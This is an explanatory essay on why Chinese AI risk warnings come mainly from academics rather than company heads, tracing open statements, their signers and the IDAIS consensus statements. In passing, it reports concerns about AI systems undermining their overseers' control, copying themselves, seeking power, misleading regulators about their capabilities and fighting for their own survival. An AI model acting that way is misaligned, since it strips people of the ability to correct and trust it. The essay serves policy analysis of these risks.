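# Scientists and company leaders as China's public voices on catastrophic AI risk

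## What the contrast claims, and how it can be judged

In China, the people who warn in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people, or escape human control, are mostly senior academics. The best known is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. The founders and chief executives of Chinese AI companies rarely give such warnings, but their American counterparts do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI are well known for speaking about these risks. In September 2026 both said that the United States and China must pace the technology to protect the human race, as Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

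Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy, while Chinese business leaders "don’t share that eagerness or ability to shape public debates". Outsiders cannot tell from a chief executive's silence whether they have no wish to speak or are afraid to. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, an essay for the New York Times, made the stronger claim that the founders of Chinese AI companies do not warn of a threat to humanity's existence at all, and that the idea is not part of Chinese tech culture.

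Academics in both China and North America warn publicly about catastrophic AI risk, so the contrast is in whether the heads of companies join them. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from China and the US and found experts in each country describing machines that improve themselves at runaway speed or escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that loss of control could become possible within a few years. Among company heads, Amodei testified to the same committee that year about threats to "humanity as a whole".

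Wasil and Durgin quote Chinese scientists and state documents but no Chinese company chiefs. That fits the claim, but it's weak evidence for it, because their Chinese search prioritized officials and academics who advise officials. They also say they did not aim to be systematic. Such a search would miss worried chief executives even if there were several.

### The companies

Nine Chinese companies matter most here. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund and still held 67.4% of it after its latest fundraising, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Yang Zhilin, 33, founded Moonshot AI with money from Alibaba and Tencent, which also compete with him, as Zhou recounts in *The Thirty-Something Coup* (2026). CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) presents Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor,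 as the founder behind Zhipu, which now also trades as Z.ai; Zhang Peng was its chief executive in 2024. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax and Jiang Daxin founded StepFun. MiniMax and Zhipu went public in January 2026, and Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* describes DeepSeek and Moonshot as possible next candidates. The other four companies are large internet groups that also build AI models. Eddie Wu became chief executive of Alibaba in 2023, and Liang Rubo took over ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2021. Ma Huateng co-founded Tencent and Robin Li co-founded Baidu, and each became his company's chief executive.

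### What counts as catastrophic risk, and who counts as a voice

Catastrophic risk, or extreme risk, is the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), gives as examples the creation of dangerous pathogens with AI's help and attacks on critical infrastructure, and distinguishes these from privacy violations, bias and harmful content. The term also excludes job losses and banned political speech. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Both dangers come up mainly in connection with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

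Scholars use different labels for this risk. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang (2025) distinguishes an "existential problem" in philosophy, an "ontological risk" in the social sciences and a "catastrophic risk" in the sciences. A speaker can therefore discuss the subject without using the expected phrase.

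A public voice is a named person who comments on the record about catastrophic risk, whether in a speech, in writing or by signing a statement. A company leader is a founder or chief executive who is running an AI company at the time. Former executives and other employees do not count as company leaders.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose, and their choices differ. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft Chinese standard whose drafters had supplied an English title containing "security". In a note to CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the translator explains that the English text nonetheless uses "safety" in most places.

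Context often shows which meaning an author intends, but the range of meanings is very wide. In 2021 a single issue of *Strategic Study of CAE*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, carried two papers on the *anquan* of AI. One discussed machines that might outgrow human control. The other, *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021), discussed information that meets requirements "at political, legal, and moral levels", a meaning that includes censorship.

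This affects how company statements should be read. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. They promised to test their models, partly by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad answers. Scott Singer of Carnegie took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this, citing a standard that China's internet regulator released three months after the pledge, with input from 10 of the 17 signatories. The standard covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions sold as a supplement tests, for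 instance, whether a model treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

The rebuttal is good evidence of what the regulator demands, but it can't show what else companies test for, and China Media Project concedes that each company has internal benchmarks. Chinese regulators also use *anquan* for more than political content. Wasil and Durgin quote a related set of requirements from 2024 in which the drafters list subversion and threats to national unity, but also tell providers to watch for models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Because the word can cover both kinds of concern in the same document, a chief executive who says his company takes *anquan* seriously tells listeners almost nothing about catastrophic risk unless he names the harm he means.

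### Why professors advise the state

Several of the Chinese scientists who warn about AI are academicians, elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The title is the highest standing honour in Chinese science. It gives its holders influence with officials as well as colleagues, and the academies run advisory projects on national policy.

Professors without the title also have access to policymakers. Sheehan notes that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and that officials consult them while developing policy, so senior scientists often have more influence than their American peers. Singer and colleagues call academics one of the main channels for policy ideas in China. They put Tsinghua at the centre of this because it leads the country in science and engineering, it has kept up foreign partnerships since its founding under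 American educational influence, and former officials such as Fu Ying, once a vice minister of foreign affairs, work there. In 2025 the university's experts were prominent in launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, so a Tsinghua professor who talks about extinction does so within a Party-led system. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a sensible account of how far such statements reflect the speakers' own views. Prominent people avoid contradicting the Party's line, and some repeat messages on instruction. But experts have considerable room where the leadership has not settled its view, and what they choose to say there is some indication of what they think. A few may be posing as far-sighted members of a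 global elite. It is harder to believe that all of this is a show for foreigners, because most of the statements the essay covers are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that had entirely Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad.

The same reasoning limits what anyone can conclude from silence. A company founder who keeps quiet may be unworried, or may be worried and see no benefit in mentioning it.

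### Before 2023

According to Singer and colleagues, concern about catastrophic risk has circulated among Chinese technical experts since at least the late 2010s. Individual thinkers raised the subject earlier. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who later led the nonprofit Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published an article on a machine "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human one. He was mostly hopeful but wrote that "whether we’ll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". The cybersecurity specialist Fang Binxing was gloomier in 2020. In a passage that Wasil and Durgin translate, he wrote that AI systems that came to defend a "right to survive" could fight human beings and bring disaster.

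The most important document of these years is a 2021 paper by Huang, Gao Wen and five co-authors on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of intelligent behaviour, where today's systems each handle a part. It came out of a consulting project that the Chinese Academy of Engineering launched in 2019. They traced the danger to three sources. Nobody can fully explain what a model is doing, algorithms and hardware fail, and a system with a will of its own may not stay obedient. They also considered an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human understanding. They wrote that unless people prepare countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

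The paper is thin as research. Sheehan points out that its arguments were already familiar abroad, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Gao and his co-authors recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then call the task extremely difficult one paragraph later. The paper is significant because of Gao, who directed a major AI laboratory, was a dean at Peking University and sat on high-level advisory bodies. As of 2024, he was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Still, he and his co-authors spoke for a minority, and they complained in the paper that academic and industry circles in China paid more attention to developing AI than to the *anquan* of AGI. By July 2024, Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

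Hints of the same worry had begun to appear in policy. In February 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy. In its first principles, published that June, the committee called for research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" (DigiChina's *Translation*). In September 2021 it published a longer document, which includes the clause "Ensure that AI is always under human control" (CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021).

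Sheehan treats that clause as the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered policy discussion. He may be right, given who chaired the committee, but the surrounding text leaves room for doubt. The sentence closes a paragraph on people's right to refuse AI services, withdraw from them and shut systems down, and much of the rest concerns privacy, bias and fairness. The committee also told readers neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks, and it specified no means of enforcement or penalties. The binding rules on AI that followed over the next year dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and officials wanted above all to keep politically sensitive material from spreading. In their accounts of the years before 2023, Sheehan and Singer et al. name scientists, advisers and ministries, but no company leaders.

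### Three tests for the cases

Judging each later case requires knowing who is speaking, what harm they name, and what post they hold at the time.

Statements by individuals need to be counted separately from statements by institutions. In March 2024 Zhang Peng, then chief executive of Zhipu, personally signed a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists on limits that AI development should not cross. That makes him a public voice, so the claim can only be that company leaders rarely speak about catastrophic risk, not that they never do. Two months later Zhipu signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The company's signature is evidence of its policy and doesn't count as a second leader speaking publicly.

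Even when a remark sounds alarming, it's necessary to check what harm the speaker had in mind. Zhang Bo, an academician at Tsinghua, told a conference in 2022 that "we have already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to steer. The dangers he had in mind then were bias and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons, so the remark doesn't count as a warning of catastrophe. On other occasions he has said that humans will lose control of machines more intelligent than they are, and those statements do count.

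Some people change posts or hold two at once. Zhang Ya-Qin was once president of Baidu, but he was director of a Tsinghua institute when he compared AI to nuclear technology, so the comparison counts as an academic's. Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. This gives him a commercial reason to stress the danger, but he does not head the company. Tang Jie is harder to classify, but he counts as a company leader as long as he helps to run Zhipu, even if he is also a professor.

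The rule also applies to Americans, so it excludes one of their most famous statements, Altman's remark that superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Chan uses the remark to illustrate the American side, but Altman wrote it early in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei's Senate testimony qualifies because he was running Anthropic when he gave it.

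## Who signed the open statements on extreme AI risk

Open statements give a rough count of who is willing to speak publicly, because signers put their names, and usually their positions, to the same text. Nonprofits in the United States and Europe have organised three with prominent Chinese signers: a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, a call for international limits on AI in September 2025, and a call to prohibit superintelligence a month later. Chinese scholars also helped write an article on extreme AI risk published in *Science* in May 2024.

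### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence whose signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explain in the preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They say they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts take these risks seriously. The statement does not commit its signers to any action. Some newsrooms treated it as a story about company chiefs, to judge by the headline of DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

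Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the Californian start-up Inflection AI, all signed. Hassabis runs DeepMind from London but is counted with the American signers because Google owns the laboratory. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted more than 370 signers at launch and named three Chinese experts among them. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor, were both at Tsinghua. Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, was at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns on extinction risk.

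Singer and colleagues wrote that Chinese "industry leaders" had also signed, but there is little support for that phrase among the names displayed on the Center for AI Safety's site. The site shows several hundred names and has a button that loads more. Besides the three academics, the displayed names include two others on the mainland, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, and three scholars at universities in Hong Kong. Two company researchers also signed: Qin Hongwei, a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, and Zhang Hongyi, a research scientist at ByteDance. Alvin Wang Graylin signed as China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics maker. Brian Tse signed as head of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety and does not build frontier models.

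Graylin is probably the closest to an industry leader in that group, unless Singer and colleagues had Zhang Ya-Qin's years at Baidu in mind. Neither man was running a Chinese AI company in 2023. No founder or chief executive of the nine most important companies appears among the displayed signatories. Liang Wenfeng only founded DeepSeek that year, so his absence when the statement launched means little, but Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were already very large.

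The displayed names do not include the heads of the big American technology groups, such as Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Their counterparts at Alibaba and Tencent are also absent. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed, as did two Meta employees. The American company heads who signed came from laboratories devoted to building advanced AI.

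### From signing a sentence to writing an article

Andrew Yao and Xue Lan do not appear among the displayed signers of the extinction statement. According to Singer and colleagues, both co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" a year later, which *Science* published on 20 May 2024 with Yoshua Bengio as first author. Bengio and his co-authors warn that people could misuse very capable AI on a large scale, and that humanity could permanently lose control of autonomous systems.

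Authorship is better evidence of conviction than a signature, because an author has to defend a whole argument to colleagues. Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, had a great deal of standing to lose, and Xue had chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. But the article can't be used to compare scientists with company leaders, because *Science* does not open its articles for signature, and a chief executive who agreed with it could not have added his name.

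### The Red Lines call

The two statements of 2025 asked governments to act, and their lists of signers look different. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the first, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations on 22 September. Its signers urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never have, such as copying itself without human approval, though the organisers also use the term for forbidden human uses of AI. Their examples include a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, but the campaign endorses no particular list of red lines.

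Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng are among the prominent signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. When they signed, Xue was dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, and Zeng was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The longer list on the call's *Individual Signatories* page also includes Zhan, by then an associate professor at Tsinghua, and Liang Zheng, vice dean of the university's institute for international AI governance. Huang Tiejun, who wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015, signed as chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

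Tang Jie also signed, as founder of Z.ai, another name for Zhipu. Elsewhere he has presented himself as a scholar, listing two Tsinghua research centres and no company on the title page of *GLM*, a slide deck about his language models. But he has a say in Zhipu's direction. In July 2026 he sent its employees a plan to concentrate on artificial general intelligence research rather than short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). So his signature counts as a company leader's, though he may have signed for a professor's reasons. Zhipu also signed as an organisation.

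No chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears among the prominent or initial signers, but several senior people from those companies do. Jakub Pachocki signed as OpenAI's chief scientist and Jason Clinton as Anthropic's chief information security officer, along with at least eight other Anthropic employees and four from OpenAI. The nearest American parallel to Tang is Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, although Altman runs the company.

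The text mentions engineered pandemics and the growing difficulty of keeping meaningful human control, but also disinformation, mass unemployment and violations of human rights. A person could sign because of any of these, so Tang's signature is weaker evidence of worry about catastrophe than signing the extinction sentence would have been.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably", as well as strong public support. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive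 tasks. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement, as Asia Business Daily reported in *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight AI developers, five American and three Chinese. Zhang Peng of Zhipu was the only one of the eight chief executives to sign. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. The tally shows no signers from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

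The Future of Life Institute's two accounts of who signed differ slightly. Its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counted Meta researchers among the signers, but its later tally has none. Those researchers may have left Meta, or the institute may have applied a stricter test. The two accounts are consistent about Zhang Peng.

About three weeks before he signed, at the launch of a new model, Zhipu AI's chief executive said superintelligence was too vague a concept to pin to a date. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* reports that he expected AI to surpass people in only some respects by then. He gave up little by agreeing not to build superintelligence yet, since he thought it was far off and wasn't sure what it was. His signature therefore deserves somewhat less weight, but it still matters because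 other chief executives could have made the same calculation and did not sign.

The American company leaders had an obvious reason not to sign the Superintelligence Statement. The extinction statement had let them express worry while continuing their work, but the Superintelligence Statement calls for a halt to building superintelligence, which the organisers say many leading AI companies openly aim to do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, says in Hardin's press release that it only requires adequate safety measures and is not a ban in the usual sense, but a company racing its rivals would probably still see it mainly as a prohibition.

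| Statement | Date | What it asks for | Chinese academics | Chinese company leaders | American company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi, Cai Hengjin | None among the names on display | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman |
| "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" | May 2024 | Attention to large-scale misuse and loss of control | Authors include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan | Not open for signature | Not open for signature |
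| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zeng, Huang Tiejun, Zhan, Liang Zheng | Tang Jie (Zhipu) | No chief executive of a leading laboratory; Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, signed |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Signers include Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin | Zhang Peng (Zhipu) | None from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI |

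These lists support the Chinese side of the contrast fairly well, since at least nine mainland academics appear across the four documents but only two company leaders, both from Zhipu. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, so both leaders come from the same small circle as most of the professors. The joint statement that Zhang Peng signed in March 2024 also came out of that circle, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. The evidence for the American side is weaker because it rests on the 2023 list. The Superintelligence Statement alone would suggest that Chinese chief executives were the more outspoken group, since one of them signed it and no American counterpart did.

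### What signature lists cannot show

Nobody outside the organising groups knows whom they approached. The Global Call for AI Red Lines invites people "of significant standing or achievement" to fill in a form, and its team reviews each submission before publishing it. Its lead organisers come from two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Scientists who already write papers with Bengio or sit on international panels would hear of such a project early, probably from a friend. The founder of a Chinese start-up might get an email from an unfamiliar organisation, or might not be contacted at all. Some of the gap in signatures between professors and executives could simply reflect whom the organisers were able to contact.

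Language may have had a similar effect. The Superintelligence Statement has a Chinese page, and scholars at Fudan University cite it in a July 2026 report, so it reached some Chinese readers. But the organisers aimed their launch at Americans. Hardin's press release leads with a poll of the American public and names Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired US admiral, but not Yao or any other Chinese signer. The subject could still be discussed in China afterwards. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng in a state newspaper, opens with an editor's note about the statement and the scientists who supported it. An executive could therefore have read about the statement in the official press, but that doesn't show whether anyone asked him to sign.

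The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that staff verified signers by email or personal contact. This confirms that each signer exists and agreed to the text, but not how strongly they hold the view. Signature totals are even less useful for judging this. By July 2026 the Superintelligence Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and almost none of the signers run AI companies in either country.

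A signature also does not predict what a company will do. Tang's plan of July 2026 came nine months after his chief executive called for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to TechNode, the plan's four technical priorities include autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Tang also singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its decisions, as a major direction for safety research. The plan does not flatly contradict the statement, since general intelligence need not mean superintelligence and the statement allows superintelligence to be developed once it is safe. Still, a system that trains itself is close to what many of the signers fear. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also kept building more capable models after they signed in 2023.

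People who agree with a warning but won't sign it are the hardest to count. An executive may accept the warning but reject the remedy, dislike the other signatories, or expect trouble from investors or officials. A missing signature doesn't reveal which reason applies. For the Americans, there is plenty of other evidence. Amodei and Altman are missing from both 2025 lists, yet in September 2026 they were calling on the United States and China to pace the technology. A Chinese founder missing from the same lists may also have spoken elsewhere, so his speeches and interviews have to be checked before anyone calls him silent.

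## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Zhang Peng signed a statement in March 2024, are a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet unofficially to discuss an issue their governments also negotiate. Each of the five meetings since October 2023 has ended in a signed statement. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, a few people from AI companies signed alongside the professors, so the lists of signatories are a second way to check who in each country's industry will take a public position.

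### Founders, organisers and working method

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists itself, the nonprofit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners in its press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, now organises the series. According to IDAIS, it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which removes one conflict of interest.

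IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the dates and places of the three middle meetings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the exact dates of the first meeting. Tsinghua published the details of the London meeting.

| Meeting | Dates | Place | Hosts and partners |
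|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | No outside host named |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (Yao is its dean), Shanghai AI Laboratory |
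| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative |

The participants write their joint statements quickly. In Beijing they compared safety research and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement by the end of the first day. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. In Venice they drafted the statement during the first half of the meeting and then took it to policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed it. In London they drafted and signed the statement within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

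The wording of the dialogues' statements sometimes varies between versions. In the Venice text that Gardels (2024) printed for Noema magazine in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the target for new research funds is eventually a third of AI research and development. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), it is "a significant fraction". The London text also differs between languages in its figures for what is at stake, and neither pair of figures appears to come from a calculation. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation, which appears beside it in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

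People can probably sign without travelling. The Toronto computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is on the list of signatories from the March 2024 Beijing meeting, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes his July 2025 trip to Shanghai as apparently his first visit to China. If he joined the Beijing meeting from abroad, a chief executive could presumably have done the same.

### Ditchley: one third of research spending

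The Ditchley signers wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is firmer, with "will" (将) where the English has "may". This may only be a translator's choice, but it shows that nobody softened the sentence for Chinese readers. The signers included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, who was then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

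The signers warned that developers' safety filters were already easy to get around and that frontier systems might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. They said later systems might escape human control altogether. They added that even an AI system that did what its makers wanted could disempower existing institutions.

They addressed most of their demands to governments. Anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability, including a copy of an open-source model, would have to register it. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also called for red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and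 before release, that the system would not cross a red line.

The signers asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budget on safety, which is the easiest of their demands on companies to check. They asked government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Some press reports gave the figure as 30 per cent, but it is one third in both the English and Chinese texts.

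The signers repeated the one-third demand in Beijing. The Venice statement includes it only in the version that Gardels printed, where it applies to independent research funds rather than to each developer's own budget. In London the signers named no fraction. After Beijing, the statements therefore gave outsiders no number against which to measure a company.

### Beijing: five red lines

In Beijing the scientists turned the general idea of a red line into a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, which the signers intended to add to later:

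- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability falls under the same rule.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
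- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

The other rules on the list depend on the rule on deception, because inspectors test a model to find out what it can do, and those tests are worthless if the model can reliably fool them.

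The rule on self-improvement still allows a system to improve itself as long as humans approve and take part. Chan writes that the leading American companies are focused on using AI to build better AI, and that Chinese companies are working on it too, although they think a runaway takeoff is still a long way off. Zhipu's July 2026 plan, which aims for "fully self-training" models, would be a good test of the rule. The company could say that its researchers approve every training run. It is harder to say whether they would also be giving "assistance" to a fully self-training model, and the signers did not define the word.

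For enforcement, the signers wanted countries to register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a red line, ideally through strict testing or mathematical proof. The most forceful proposal would make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether its domestic rules met an international standard. This would require a large concession from both Washington and Beijing, which would have to let outsiders judge how they regulate a strategic technology.

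The Beijing statement had more Chinese signatories than the Ditchley one, and the group was more senior. Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, all signed for the first time.

### Venice: institutions to enforce them

The third meeting took up the problem of enforcing the Beijing lines, and the signers offered three proposals.

The first was emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would meet under an international body and agree on model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs defined in advance that trigger a response.

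The second was a "safety assurance framework". Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited tests. Before releasing a model that exceeded the threshold, a developer would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the case, and monitoring would continue after release. For the riskiest models, a state could require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training.

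The third proposal was research on verification, meaning ways for a state to check a developer's safety claims and eventually another state's claims. The signers mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The other two proposals probably depend on this one, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating and cannot check its promises has little reason to hold back its own companies.

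The signers also asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation separate from the wider competition over AI capabilities. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng signed again, with two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped convene the meeting, is marked as a Venice signer on one of the organisers' lists but is missing from the other.

### Shanghai and London: from future dangers to present ones

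The first three texts placed the worst dangers in the future, but with increasing urgency. The Ditchley text placed them in "the coming decades" and the Beijing text "within our lifetimes". The Venice text warned that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time".

In Shanghai, the signers wrote that some of today's AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control, and they gave examples and case studies. Concordia AI, whose head Brian Tse signed the text, sees this as a sign of greater urgency. That seems right, but a model can work against its overseers without escaping them, and the signers still wrote of escape as something that "advanced future AI systems" might do.

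The signers again made three demands. Governments should require developers to rigorously evaluate and monitor their models before and after release. Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safety to a finished product. The Chinese signers included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant. He isn't on the list of signers, but two of his researchers are.

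The London statement has the shortest deadline and a different subject, cybersecurity. Its signers, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them, predict that within a year, people or groups with minimal capacity and no government backing will gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. They list hospitals, water systems, power grids and financial markets among the possible targets, and consider some damage likely because preparation has been too slow. The statement puts biological misuse next, "on a slower timeline". It mentions loss of control once, near the end, as one of the later risks for which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

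The London text's one-year forecast concerns cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists, so the five texts don't show extinction moving from decades away to next year. The word "existential" appears in the Ditchley and Beijing statements but not in the Venice or London ones. The founders may have concluded that governments will act sooner on the threat of an attack on a power grid than on the threat of human extinction. That would be reasonable in China, where Chan says cybersecurity is one of two large-scale AI threats that have received special attention. The London forecast runs until April 2027, so it is too early to judge its accuracy.

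In London, the scientists also asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They want a legal compact to fix these levels because they consider voluntary commitments insufficient. They think delay is especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a developer cannot take such a release back. This would hit Chinese companies hard, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all released open-weight models. For biological risks, the scientists suggest that developers of open-weight models remove dangerous material from the training data, though they admit that this would only slow the spread of the knowledge.

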